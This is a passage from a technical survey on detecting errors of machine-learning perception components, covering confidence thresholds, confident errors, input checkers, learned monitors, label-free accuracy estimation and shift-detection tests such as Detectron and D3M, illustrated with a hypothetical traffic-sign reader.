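That estimate is the rule's weak point. Narasimhan and colleagues tested the rule on ImageNet with eight sets of unfamiliar images, using two existing detection scores in place of the ratio. Half the images in each test set were unfamiliar, and answering an unfamiliar image counted three times as much as misclassifying a familiar one. With the first score, the rule did better than softmax confidence on five sets and worse on three. It reduced the average weighted risk from 0.241 to 0.145 on photographs of faces, but increased it from 0.325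 to 0.378 on ImageNet-O, a collection designed to be hard to detect. With the second score, the rule did worse than softmax confidence on all eight sets.

Unlabelled images from actual use can improve the estimate. In another experiment, the researchers added unlabelled images to the training data of a classifier trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. One in ten of these images came from the same unfamiliar source as the later test images. The rule then beat softmax confidence on all six test sets. On photographs of places, for instance, it reduced the risk from 0.338 to 0.199. The advantage was less reliable when the unfamiliar images in training and testing came from different sources.

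### Comparing an input with past right and wrong predictions

Heng and Soh start from a classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Let $p_c(x)$ be the density of the input $x$ among those that the component classifies correctly, and $p_w(x)$ its density among those that it gets wrong. The best score is then the likelihood ratio

$$s(x) = \frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)}.$$

A threshold on this ratio accepts the fewest wrong predictions of any rule that rejects the same share of correct ones. If the component's overall accuracy is $a$, the odds that its prediction for $x$ is right are $s(x)\,a/(1-a)$. The ratio therefore ranks inputs by their true chance of being classified correctly, as Chow's rule requires.

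The two densities are unknown, so Heng and Soh approximate the ratio with distances. They store the features of the training images in two groups, correctly classified and misclassified. For a new image, they find the nearest neighbours in each group. If the typical distance is 2 to the correct group and 4 to the misclassified group, the score is ln(4/2) = 0.69. A score below zero means the image lies closer to the misclassified group. They can also add the margin to this score to combine information from the features and the raw scores.

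The table gives the AURC in percent for softmax confidence, the margin alone, and the margin combined with the distance score. CLIP is a network that matches images with text descriptions. The shifted test sets also contain familiar inputs.

| Network and test data | Softmax | Margin | Margin and distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ImageNet | 9.08 | 4.83 | 3.98 |
| CLIP, with sketches added | 12.3 | 6.84 | 6.13 |
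| CLIP, with corrupted images added | 15.1 | 12.6 | 11.3 |
| EVA, ImageNet | 3.32 | 2.33 | 2.31 |
| EVA, with corrupted images added | 6.41 | 5.50 | 5.38 |
| Language model, Amazon reviews | 12.2 | 12.4 | 12.0 |
| Language model, with new reviewers added | 13.9 | 14.1 | 13.8 |

On images, most of the improvement over softmax comes from the margin, and the distances add a smaller amount. On reviews, all three scores perform nearly equally well. The proof of optimality does not settle what happens under shift, because it requires the densities of the inputs the component will receive in use, and Heng and Soh estimate them from training images. If fog causes errors that look unlike any past error, the stored features may not help detect them.

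The comparison with past errors is essential. For CLIP on ImageNet, plain distance to the nearest training images, which does not separate right from wrong predictions, had an AURC of 10.5%, worse than softmax. The version that separates them had an AURC of 4.60% without using the margin. Plain distance measures how unfamiliar an image is, and a familiar image can still be hard to classify.

This may explain why feature distance did poorly in *ShiftGuard*. Gogulapati measured how far an image's features were from the average for correctly classified images in the predicted class, but did not compare them with past errors. On CIFAR-10, softmax confidence detected errors with an AUROC of 0.923, compared with 0.822 for distance and 0.881 for confidence, entropy and distance combined. Among the 5,000 most trusted of 10,000 predictions, 8 were wrong when ranked by softmax confidence and 34 when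 ranked by the combination.

The weaker ranking also made a guarantee harder to obtain. Gogulapati used 250 labelled calibration images to look for thresholds whose selective risk was provably at most 5%. With softmax confidence, such a threshold existed and gave a coverage of about 71%. With the three combined signals, no threshold qualified, so the component would have had to reject everything. With 1,000 calibration images, coverage was 84.8% for softmax confidence and 80.6% for the combined signals.

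*ShiftGuard* reports a single training run and no experiments with shifted images. It therefore shows the drawbacks a simple distance score can have under normal conditions, but not whether the score's benefits in fog would outweigh them.

### Where confidence still works

Confidence remains useful under some mild shifts. In Lehmann and colleagues' experiments, one of the photograph encoders, ViT-L/16, had a calibration error of 2 points on clean images and 4 points under severity-3 blur. The seven photograph encoders averaged 7 points under the same blur, compared with 24 under severity-3 cloud.

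Natural shifts can be mild too. Liang and colleagues tested a classifier of wild animals on photographs from cameras in new locations. With softmax confidence, the AURC was 10.0% for familiar locations and 10.1% for a mixture in which most images came from new ones. For Amazon reviews, adding new reviewers raised the AURC from 12.3% to 14.0%. The component made more errors on this mixture, but its confidence ranking remained nearly as good. On a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (useless), Heng and Soh scored the ranking at 0.37 for familiar reviewers and 0.40 for the mixture.

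In all these cases, the researchers knew the shift was mild because they had the right answers. An engineer without those answers needs either an alarm based on many inputs or a small labelled sample from the new conditions. Such a sample can quickly reveal a large failure. For example, out of 100 independent answers, the sign reader would get one or two wrong on average under normal conditions and about 16 wrong under the changed ones.

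## Which errors fall outside every state that confidence defines?

Under the changed conditions, 1,500 of the sign reader's 10,000 predictions are wrong but have a score of 0.8 or more. An engineer who defines the degraded state by low scores would classify all of these errors as normal.

### Why more thresholds do not help

Let $s(x)$ be the score of the prediction for input $x$. Suppose an engineer uses a threshold $t$ to define two outcomes:

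$$\text{degraded: } s(x) < t, \qquad \text{normal: } s(x) \ge t.$$

A confident error has $s(x) \ge t$, so it counts as normal. This follows from the definitions for any score and threshold. Scholz, Hauer and colleagues make the same point about rejecting predictions below a threshold in *Improvement of Rejection for AI Safety through Loss-Based Monitoring*.

The engineer could add a third state, "doubtful", for scores from 0.8 to 0.9. In the test results used earlier to calculate the calibration error, 70 of the 150 confident errors fall into this band and 80 score 0.9 or more. The new state relabels the 70 errors as doubtful, along with 1,180 correct predictions, but the other 80 errors still count as normal. However many times the engineer splits the top band, any errors in the highest one will still count as normal.

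Even if the score were perfectly calibrated, a mean confidence of 98% across the top band's 8,000 predictions would imply about 160 errors.

Raising the confidence threshold catches only some confident errors. Moving the sign reader's threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 catches 70 more errors, but it also rejects 17 correct answers for each error caught.

Some errors can be caught only with a better score. If an image classifier makes one right and one wrong prediction, both with a softmax confidence of 0.97, no threshold on that score can separate them. Because the two images differ, a score that uses more information about them, such as Heng and Soh's distances to past errors, may still rank the right prediction above the wrong one.

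Some errors cannot be detected from the image alone. Suppose snow reduces a sign to a red and white smudge, and the sign underneath is a yield sign in nine cases out of ten and a stop sign in the tenth. If the ten images are identical, any score computed from the image is the same for all of them. The component can accept all ten or reject all ten, but it cannot reject only the stop sign that it misreads as a yield sign. Detecting that error requires information from another source, such as a map or a second camera.

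### Why confidence can rise far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that some networks become almost certain about inputs that are nothing like their training data. The result applies to networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The proof multiplies an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$:

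1. Each unit is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants, so every raw score is a linear function of the input plus a constant.
2. There are finitely many on-off patterns, and each holds in one region of the input space. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line that leaves a region never returns to it.
3. As $\alpha$ grows, the point $\alpha x$ moves along a straight line. It can pass through each region only once, so it eventually enters a region that it never leaves.
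4. In that last region, the raw score of class $k$ is $\alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$, where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed. The class with the largest slope $v_k \cdot x$, called $m$ here, eventually takes the lead, and its lead keeps growing.

The softmax confidence in class $m$ is then

$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{k \ne m} e^{-\alpha\,(v_m - v_k)\cdot x \,+\, a_k - a_m}}.$$

Every exponential shrinks towards zero as $\alpha$ grows, so the confidence approaches 1.

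For example, suppose the raw scores in the last region are $2\alpha$ for "stop", $1.5\alpha + 1$ for "yield" and $\alpha$ for "speed limit". At $\alpha = 1$, the network predicts "yield" with a confidence of 0.55. At $\alpha = 4$, it predicts "stop" with a confidence of 0.72, which rises to 0.98 at $\alpha = 10$ even though scaling has added no evidence that the image shows a stop sign.

The theorem has three conditions. First, no two classes may have identical weights $v_k$ in the last region. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak, but it can fail if all the units in a layer are off, because the raw scores are then constant. Second, two classes must not tie for the largest slope, which happens only for rare inputs. Third, it must be possible to scale the input without limit.

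Temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a constant, slows the rise in confidence but does not change its limit of 1. The margin between the two highest raw scores also grows with $\alpha$, so it is no safer as a measure of confidence. An ensemble can do better if its members predict different classes as $\alpha$ grows. For example, if confidence approaches 1 for "stop" in three networks and for "yield" in the other two, the highest averaged confidence approaches only 0.6.

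Real images do not meet the third condition, because pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues therefore tested the effect on random noise. The median scaling factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence was 8.1 for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 for one trained on MNIST. They then moved the scaled pixel values back into the valid range. On each of the four datasets, at least 98.7% of the resulting noise images still had a confidence above 95%.

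High confidence therefore does not prove that an input resembles the training data. But a car's camera rarely delivers random noise, so an engineer cannot use the experiment to estimate how often such errors will occur on the road. The effect also depends on the type of network. In a radial basis function network, the units' outputs weaken as an input gets farther from stored training examples. Hein and colleagues prove that far from those examples, the network's confidence falls towards an equal share for each class.

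### Familiar-looking objects and misleading features

Errors on realistic images matter more in practice. Hein and colleagues also tested their networks on images of objects from classes absent from the training data. They compared ordinary training with a method that also trains the network to give every class the same probability on noise images, including the variations of each noise image that the network classifies most confidently.

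| Network and test images | Mean confidence, ordinary training | Mean confidence, training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 network, its own test images | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 network, random noise | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10 network, house numbers | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10 network, CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| MNIST network, clothing | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| MNIST network, handwritten letters | 0.82 | 0.75 |

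Training with noise greatly reduced confidence on images that look unlike the training data. It made little or no difference for photographs in the same style as CIFAR-10, or for handwritten letters, which look like digits. A sign classifier trained this way might reject a photo of a cow but still label a red and white "no entry" sign as a stop sign with high confidence.

Misleading features, such as the bright red colour of stop signs, can cause confident errors on familiar classes too. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes a classifier trained only on images of black dogs and white or brown cats. It may learn to rely on colour alone and classify white dogs as cats with high confidence.

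People can also deliberately alter an input so that a model gets it wrong with high confidence. Weather and sensor faults can have a similar effect. In Lehmann and colleagues' satellite tests, such corruption caused errors with confidence above 0.9 on about a tenth of the images.

### Objects that a detector misses

A classifier scores every image, but an object detector, which marks the objects in a scene with boxes, scores only the boxes it draws. If it draws no box around a pedestrian, the output contains no score for that pedestrian, and a threshold has nothing to reject.

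A threshold also affects a detector differently from a classifier. When a classifier's score is too low, the component abstains and the car can switch to fallback mode. When a box scores too low, the detector usually drops it, and the output for that part of the scene is the same as for an empty road. If a detector draws boxes around 96 of 100 pedestrians and 6 of those boxes score below the threshold, the car receives 90 boxes and no warning about the other 10 pedestrians. Raising the threshold would worsen the problem by dropping more boxes.

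Selective risk can hide missed detections because it covers only the answers given. If a detector correctly boxes 90 of 100 pedestrians and draws no other boxes, the error rate among its boxes is zero, although it has missed a tenth of the pedestrians. To count the misses, an engineer needs labelled scenes or another sensor.

A laser scanner can detect an obstacle without recognizing it. But Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that its signal is not enough to tell a pedestrian from a moving vehicle. A car that stopped for every obstacle the laser found would avoid the consequences of many missed detections but stop too often to be useful.

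### Searching for confident errors

Researchers often call confident errors "unknown unknowns" and low-confidence errors "known unknowns". To save labelling effort, people often check only the low-confidence predictions. Confidence correlates with performance, as Google Research points out in *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*, so this check finds many errors, but it misses all the confident ones.

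Random checks find these errors slowly. *Beat the Machine*, by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, gives the example of a classifier that finds hate speech on web pages so that advertisers can avoid it. If one page in 1,000 contains hate speech and the classifier misses 5% of those pages, a reviewer has to read about 20,000 random pages to find one miss.

The researchers instead paid people to look for pages that the classifier got wrong. In their first design, players had to wait a long time for other people to judge each page. When the researchers added immediate feedback from the classifier, players mostly submitted harmless pages that it had flagged, since these were easier to find than missed hate speech. The final version therefore had a separate task for each kind of error. It paid up to 50 cents per page, and the payment rose with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer.

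The researchers compared pages from the game with a random sample spread evenly over the range of confidence scores. For hate speech, 27% of the pages from the game were errors, compared with 9% of the sample. For adult content, errors made up 16% of the sample and more than 25% of the pages from the game. In a quarter of the errors that players found, the classifier had labeled the page harmless with 100% confidence.

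The comparison makes the game look somewhat more effective than it was, because players could see the classifier's answer before submitting a page and could discard unpromising pages without lowering the success rate. An engineer also cannot use the 27% figure to estimate the residual error rate, because players chose the pages for being difficult.

The errors had some pattern, since a new model that Attenberg and colleagues trained on the pages from the game learned to classify other such pages fairly well. It did poorly on the errors from the random sample, and a model trained on those did poorly on the game's pages, so the two methods had found different weaknesses. Later projects built on the idea. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a public challenge to find misclassified photographs, which drew 13,000 submissions. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns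 of Predictive Models* presents a method that derives simple rules to approximate the model's confident predictions, then asks people to challenge the rules.

Lakkaraju and colleagues automated the choice of what to check, leaving people only to supply the correct labels. Their method takes all predictions of one important class with a confidence above 0.65, and works in two steps. It first groups inputs that have similar features and similar confidence scores. It then decides, one input at a time, which group to sample from next, choosing the group with the largest value of

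$$\bar u_i + b_i.$$

Here $\bar u_i$ is the average reward from group $i$ so far. In the image experiment, finding an error added 0.8 points and checking a correct prediction subtracted 0.2. The bonus $b_i$ is large for groups the method has rarely sampled, so that the method doesn't settle on one group too early. Because each input can be checked only once, a group can run out of errors, so the method gives less weight to older results.

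In one test, the researchers trained a classifier on black dogs and on cats of other colours, as in the white-dog example. The method sampled heavily from groups containing white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and much less from white cats, which the classifier had seen in training. With checks limited to 20% of the candidates, it collected more reward than checking at random, checking the least confident predictions, or checking the images least like the training data.

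The method depends on confident errors forming clusters that the available features can describe. Otherwise, it can do no better than a blind search. The tests favoured this assumption because the researchers created the clusters in three of the four datasets by removing whole groups from the training data. The threshold of 0.65 was also low, so some of the "unknown unknowns" would have counted as uncertain for the sign reader.

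### Checks that do not rely on the score

The main reply to the partition argument is to add a check that does not use the confidence score. For example, Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest blocking a model's output whenever an input falls into a group with known errors.

In experiments on fail-controlled classifiers, Zoppi and colleagues tested input checkers, which are second classifiers that decide whether an input is known or unknown. The component withholds its output if the checker classifies the input as unknown. The researchers compared this method with confidence thresholds and with a combination that withholds an output if either method would.

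The clearest result came from MetroPT, a dataset of sensor readings from a control system that can develop air and oil leaks. The main classifier, an ensemble of decision trees called XGBoost, classified readings as normal or abnormal. The researchers removed all oil leaks from its training data, so the oil-leak readings that made up 12% of the test set were unknown to it.

| Check | Outputs withheld | Wrong outputs passed on | Share of withheld outputs that were wrong |
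|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 12.57% | – |
| Confidence threshold of 0.8 | 0.01% | 12.57% | 17% |
| Threshold set to withhold about 15% | 12.79% | 11.43% | 9% |
| Input checker | 12.51% | 0.13% | 99% |

Nearly all the errors had a confidence above 0.8, so a component with that threshold would have seemed healthy while it was wrong on an eighth of its inputs. The stricter threshold was worse than withholding outputs at random, in which case 12.57% of the withheld outputs would have been wrong. The input checker caught 99% of the errors and withheld hardly any correct outputs.

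The checks were less precise on other data. CICIDS18 is a dataset of network attacks, and STL-10 is a collection of photographs. For the image tests, the researchers rotated some of the pictures, changed their colours or added noise. All three rows show a combination of an input checker and a confidence threshold:

| Data and main classifier | Errors without checks | Wrong outputs passed on | Outputs withheld |
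|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS18, random forest | 12.3% | 2.3% | 24% |
| CICIDS18, logistic regression | 24.5% | 1.1% | 76% |
| STL-10, AlexNet | 40.8% | 13.9% | 52% |

In the random forest case, 59% of the withheld outputs were correct. The logistic regression case had the lowest residual error rate, 1.1%, but the component answered only 24% of inputs, so its selective risk was 4.5%. For another network, tested on photographs of fruit, one combination caught 86% of the errors but withheld three correct outputs for every wrong one.

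The MetroPT result also depends on the data used to train the checker. The input checkers were supervised classifiers, in this case a decision tree, so they needed labelled examples of both known and unknown data. Zoppi and colleagues state that they hid the oil leaks from the main classifier, but they don't state where the checker's examples of unknown data came from. If these included oil leaks, the drop from 12.57% to 0.13% shows that a decision tree can recognize a failure it was trained on. An engineer with labelled examples of oil leaks could train the main classifier on them instead. To show that the checker detects new failures, the researchers would have to hide a type of failure from both classifiers and then test them on it.

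### Monitors that learn from past errors

A monitor can also learn directly from the main component's mistakes. Scholz and colleagues ran a trained classifier on labelled images it had not seen and recorded its loss on each. The loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier gave to the right class, so a confident error has a very high loss. They then trained a second network to predict from the image alone whether the loss would be high.

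On German traffic signs, the main classifier was wrong on 9.5% of images. The monitor and a softmax threshold of 0.8 left similar residual error rates, at very different costs:

| | Residual error rate | Images rejected | Correct predictions rejected per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned monitor | 2.1% | 44.7% | 5.0 |
| Softmax threshold | 2.3% | 14.8% | 1.1 |

The monitor caught errors at all levels of confidence, including the high-confidence errors that the threshold can never catch. But the two methods caught a similar number of errors in total, so the monitor must have missed many low-confidence errors that the threshold caught.

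The monitor rejects many correct predictions partly because of how a high loss is defined. Scholz and colleagues set the limit at 0.005 for traffic signs, so the monitor learned to reject any image for which the right class would get a probability below about 99.5%. They had found that the monitor did not learn properly when the limit was close to the value that separates right from wrong predictions. Good classifiers make few errors, so a monitor has few examples to learn from.

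SPROUT addresses this shortage by learning from many datasets at once. Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli (2023), in *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers*, built it around nine uncertainty measures. Two use the main classifier's probabilities. Others compare its prediction with those of different classifiers, check whether similar inputs get the same label, or test how well a network trained to compress and rebuild typical inputs rebuilds the current input. A random forest then uses all nine measures to decide whether to withhold the output.

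SPROUT's random forest learned from more than 13 million labelled predictions made by eight classifiers on 29 datasets. The researchers tested it on four other datasets, but several of the measures still need labelled training data from each new task.

SPROUT did best with logistic regression on a dataset of network attacks, where the model was wrong on 22.63% of inputs. SPROUT withheld 22.64% of the outputs, and the rest contained no errors. With a decision tree on another network dataset, it cut errors from about 15% to 7%, but two in five of the outputs it withheld were correct.

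The measures that compare several classifiers accounted for 87% of the importance in the random forest's decisions, while the two based on the main classifier's probabilities accounted for 6%. SPROUT therefore relies mostly on disagreement between classifiers, so errors that they all share can still go undetected. Some of its success with weak classifiers may come from the strength of the classifiers it compares them with, which include XGBoost. If so, an engineer might do better to use the stronger classifier instead.

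Another approach estimates how reliable the component is under the present conditions, without judging the single prediction. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, did this for a classifier of speed-limit signs. They added five levels of haze and five levels of blur to 4,110 images, which gave 25 test sets, and measured the classifier's accuracy on each. They labelled a set "normal operation" if accuracy was above 70%, "limited speed" if between 40% and 70%, and "stop" if lower. They then trained a second network to predict the label from a single image.

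These labels come from measured accuracy, so they are closer to the definition of a degraded state than any confidence-based label. The monitor correctly labelled 92% of the test images, compared with 60% for a monitor that always chose "normal operation". However, training and testing used the same levels of artificial haze and blur, and the random split could have put different versions of the same photograph in both the training and test sets. The result does not show how the monitor would perform in real fog, or with problems other than haze and blur. Up to 30% of the sign readings in a set labelled "normal operation" could also be wrong.

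Ferreira and colleagues conclude from their survey that current research does not allow a definitive judgement on how well detection methods work. Researchers have evaluated the methods in different ways and reached conflicting results, and several methods did poorly when others retested them. A check that uses only the input can also miss errors on familiar inputs, so it works best for a component that rarely fails within its intended conditions.

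The partition argument also applies to the added checks. Suppose the sign reader under normal conditions gets an input checker that catches 60% of the 150 confident errors and wrongly rejects 5% of the 9,100 confident correct predictions. The residual error rate falls from 1.5% to 0.6%, and coverage falls from 92.5% to about 87%. The remaining 60 errors have high scores and pass the input check, so they still fall within the normal state when both signals define it.

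## Can a stream of scores show that the whole component has degraded?

A degraded state lasts over many inputs, so the scores of the last 10,000 images might reveal it even though a single low score cannot. An engineer can summarize these scores in one number and raise an alarm when it moves too far from its normal value. The alarm is useful only if the number still changes with accuracy after conditions change.

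### Average confidence and the abstention rate

The simplest summary is the mean confidence, which equals the accuracy if the score is calibrated under the new conditions. In Lehmann and colleagues' satellite tests, the score was not calibrated under moderate cloud, where mean confidence was still about 69% but accuracy was 34%. Mean confidence had fallen noticeably, so an alarm on it could have gone off, but the mean would have greatly understated the drop in accuracy.

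The abstention rate, by contrast, tracks accuracy only if the error rates among certain and uncertain predictions stay the same. For the sign reader, these rates are 1.62% and 46.7%. If abstentions doubled to 15% and both rates held, the total error rate would rise from 5% to 0.15 × 46.7% + 0.85 × 1.62% = 8.4%. Under the changed conditions introduced earlier, the sign reader abstains on 8% of images, and the same formula gives an error rate of 5.2%. The true error rate is 20%, because most of the errors are now among the certain predictions.

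Random variation can also hide such a small change. Over 10,000 independent images, the abstention rate has a standard deviation of 0.26 percentage points, so a rise from 7.5% to 8% is barely distinguishable from chance, and over 1,000 images it would be indistinguishable.

Both summaries can also change when accuracy doesn't. Dim light may lower the scores of predictions that remain correct, which would increase abstentions without increasing errors.

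Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, describe another weakness of confidence. After a shift, a model may assign nearly everything to a few classes with high confidence. If a red film on the lens made the sign reader answer "stop" to every image with a confidence of 0.98, the mean confidence would look excellent. They therefore also measure how widely the predictions spread over the classes. One measure subtracts the mean entropy of the individual outputs from the entropy of the average output over all images. This is the formula for ensemble disagreement, applied to different images instead of different models. It is zero when the output is identical for every image. Measures that combine confidence and spread generally did best in their comparison, but they can mislead when the classes really are very unequal, because a road with only stop signs would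 look the same as the red film.

### Turning confidence into an accuracy estimate

An engineer who has labelled test data can correct for a known gap between confidence and accuracy. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, found that average confidence was too optimistic as an estimate of accuracy, but that its change from one dataset to another was informative. Their method, difference of confidences, subtracts the fall in mean confidence from the accuracy on the test set:

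$$\hat a_{\text{new}} = a_{\text{test}} - (c_{\text{test}} - c_{\text{new}}),$$

where $a$ is accuracy and $c$ is mean confidence. The estimate is exact if the gap between confidence and accuracy stays the same.

Average thresholded confidence, which Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) propose in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, uses a count instead. The engineer chooses a threshold $t$ so that the share of test predictions scoring below it equals the error rate on the test set. The share of new predictions below $t$ is then the estimated error rate:

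$$P_{\text{test}}(s < t) = 1 - a_{\text{test}}, \qquad \hat a_{\text{new}} = 1 - P_{\text{new}}(s < t).$$

The number of predictions below $t$ has to stay equal to the number of wrong predictions, but they need not be the same predictions. The threshold $t$ also has a different purpose from the abstention threshold. For the sign reader, $t$ is lower than the abstention threshold of 0.8, because 750 test predictions score below 0.8 and the method requires only 500 below $t$.

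The next table applies both methods to the sign reader in light fog, using invented figures and assuming a mean confidence of 93% under the changed conditions.

| | Test set | Light fog | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 94% | 84% | 93% |
| Share of scores below $t$ | 5% | 14% | at most 8% |
| Estimate from difference of confidences | 95% | 85% | 94% |
| Estimate from average thresholded confidence | 95% | 86% | at least 92% |
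| True accuracy | 95% | 85% | 80% |

Both estimates are good in the fog, where confidence falls along with accuracy, but they miss most of the drop in accuracy under the changed conditions. The 92% figure does not depend on the assumed mean confidence, because only 800 predictions score below 0.8 and so at most 800 can score below the lower threshold $t$.

### How close do the estimates come?

Garg and colleagues report that their method estimated accuracy two to four times more precisely than earlier ones, over many kinds of shift. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and more recent test in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*. They tested MOVAL, their software tool for estimating a model's performance from unlabelled data, in 6,572 settings across six tasks.

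MOVAL mainly adds class-wise calibration. A model trained on classes of very unequal size tends to be overconfident when it predicts a common class and underconfident when it predicts a rare one. A single correction for all classes can make these errors cancel on the test set, but they no longer cancel if the mix of classes changes. MOVAL therefore fits a separate temperature, confidence difference or threshold for each predicted class. Its ensemble version averages three estimators.

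The table gives the average distance between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. The two CIFAR columns each cover 95 synthetic corruptions, and the skin column covers photographs from seven collections not used in training. All rows except the last use softmax confidence.

| Estimator | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.6 | 46.7 | 20.8 |
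| Average confidence after temperature scaling | 6.5 | 6.1 | 11.0 |
| Difference of confidences | 11.7 | 9.0 | 15.3 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 4.1 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| The same with one threshold per class | 3.5 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| MOVAL ensemble | 2.8 | 2.5 | 3.9 |

Uncorrected average confidence is useless as an estimate here. Over the three tasks, the best existing method had an average error of 4.9 points, which the ensemble reduced to 3.1. That is accurate enough to notice a collapse in accuracy, but not to check whether the sign reader's error rate is 5% or 8%.

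Other measures of performance were harder to estimate. Sensitivity is the share of a class's cases that the model finds, so in medicine a low value means missed disease. The ensemble's estimates of it in the classification tasks were still off by an average of 15.8 points, down from 19.4. For precision, the share of a class's predictions that are right, the average error was 24.1 points, down from 27.3. In tasks where the model outlines organs or lesions in scans, the error in the estimated overlap with the correct outline roughly halved, from 7.1 to 3.4 points for 2D images and from 16.1 to 7.7 for 3D images.

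Changes in the mix of classes remained a problem. When the CIFAR-10 test data contained only the two rarest classes, class-wise calibration reduced the average error from 27.0 points to 21.7, which is still very large. Li and colleagues also chose a different combination of estimators for each task and measure. An engineer with a new task has to make that choice without knowing the true accuracy.

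### Two towns with the same scores

A better estimator could reduce these errors, but no estimator that works without labels can be right in every case. Suppose snow covers some of the signs in two towns. In each town, the sign reader receives the same 10,000 images and produces the same scores, with 9,200 certain predictions and 800 uncertain ones. In 1,350 of the certain predictions, it labels a red and white smudge "yield" with a confidence of 0.95. The smudges are yield signs in the first town, where the component's total error rate is 6.5%, and stop signs in the second, where the rate is 20%.

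If the accepted error rate is 10%, the component is degraded only in the second town. But a monitor that uses images and scores has the same data in both towns, so it raises an alarm in both or in neither. Deciding at random whether to raise an alarm doesn't help, because a monitor with a 5% chance of a false alarm in the first town also has a 5% chance of detecting the degraded state in the second. Adding more scores, models or unlabelled images doesn't help either, as long as these are the same in both towns.

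Garg and colleagues consider an engineer who knows everything about the old inputs and their labels, and everything about the new inputs except their labels. A method that must work for any classifier can then determine accuracy on the new inputs if and only if the engineer's assumptions leave just one possibility for how likely each class is given each image. For a particular classifier, less knowledge can be enough. For example, if the sign reader labels an image "speed limit" and the engineer knows only that the sign is either "stop" or "yield", the engineer can still tell that the prediction is wrong.

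Accuracy is identifiable under either of two common assumptions. Under covariate shift, the engineer can weight each test error by how much more common that kind of image has become, provided every kind of image met in use also occurred in the test population. Under label shift, the engineer can weight the errors by class. The two assumptions can give opposite answers for the same data.

For example, a simpler sign reader might distinguish only stop and yield signs. Its images are either red or pale, and it answers "stop" for red and "yield" for pale. In the test set, 650 of 1,000 images are red, but in use only 500 of 1,000 are.

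| Images per 1,000 | Test set | In use, under label shift | In use, under covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, stop sign | 450 | 180 | 346 |
| Red, yield sign (error) | 200 | 320 | 154 |
| Pale, stop sign (error) | 50 | 20 | 71 |
| Pale, yield sign | 300 | 480 | 429 |
| Error rate | 25% | 34% | 22.5% |

The share of red images could have fallen to 50% through either label shift or covariate shift. Under label shift, red images are rarer because stop signs are rarer, and the component has got worse. Under covariate shift, a red image is as likely to show a stop sign as before, and the component has improved. Telling which shift occurred requires outside knowledge.

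Garg and colleagues give a similar example with two bell-shaped distributions and state that the two error rates differ for every classifier. This claim is slightly too strong, because the rates are the same if the classes were equally common in the test set and the classifier puts its boundary halfway between the distributions.

### Looking for models that could disagree

Some monitors test for harm without estimating accuracy. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) introduced one called Detectron in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*. It trains additional classifiers to agree with the component on the training data while disagreeing with it as much as possible on new inputs. These goals conflict when the new inputs resemble the training data, so the classifiers can disagree much only on unfamiliar inputs. A high disagreement rate triggers the alarm, and the test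 can work with as few as ten inputs.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, object that such a test can raise a false alarm. Suppose the new inputs lie in a region without training data, but the component happens to classify all of them correctly. Other classifiers could still fit the training data and disagree on these inputs. The disagreement would then be high because the training data do not determine the answers, even though the component's answers are correct.

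Their experiment supports this objection less well than their argument does. On a health survey dataset, Detectron raised false alarms in 1,126 of 1,700 runs with 100 inputs and in 1,493 with 1,000 inputs, and it raised no correct ones. These inputs came from before the shift began, so the alarms suggest that the test was badly calibrated in this experiment, not that it was reacting to harmless shifts. With more inputs, which included the shift, Detectron caught 96% to 98% of harmful shifts, but about 60% of its alarms were false.

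Detectron also needs the training data and a new round of training for every batch. D3M, by Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, avoids both. It works as follows:

1. **Train:** The engineer trains the component with a special last layer. For each input, this layer gives a probability distribution over the raw scores instead of one fixed set. The component's prediction is the class with the highest probability after averaging over this distribution.
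2. **Sample models:** For a batch of $m$ normal inputs, the monitor draws raw scores at random from these distributions, turns them into class probabilities, and draws one label per input. The resulting list of labels stands for one alternative model. The monitor creates 5,000 of them.
3. **Find the maximum disagreement rate:** It computes the share of the batch on which each alternative differs from the component, and keeps the largest share, $\phi$.
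4. **Set the reference quantile:** It repeats steps 2 and 3 on 1,000 batches of normal inputs. For a false alarm rate of 10%, the limit is the value that 90% of the results stay below.
5. **Monitor:** In use, it computes $\phi$ for each new batch and raises an alarm if the result reaches the limit.

For example, if the limit for batches of 20 images is 35%, an alternative that differs from the component on 9 of 20 new images (45%) triggers an alarm. No step after training needs correct labels.

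The table shows how often D3M detected three shifts known to lower accuracy. The false alarm rate on familiar data was below 10% in every case.

| Shift | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs | 100 inputs | 200 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, patients from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% | 93% | 99% |
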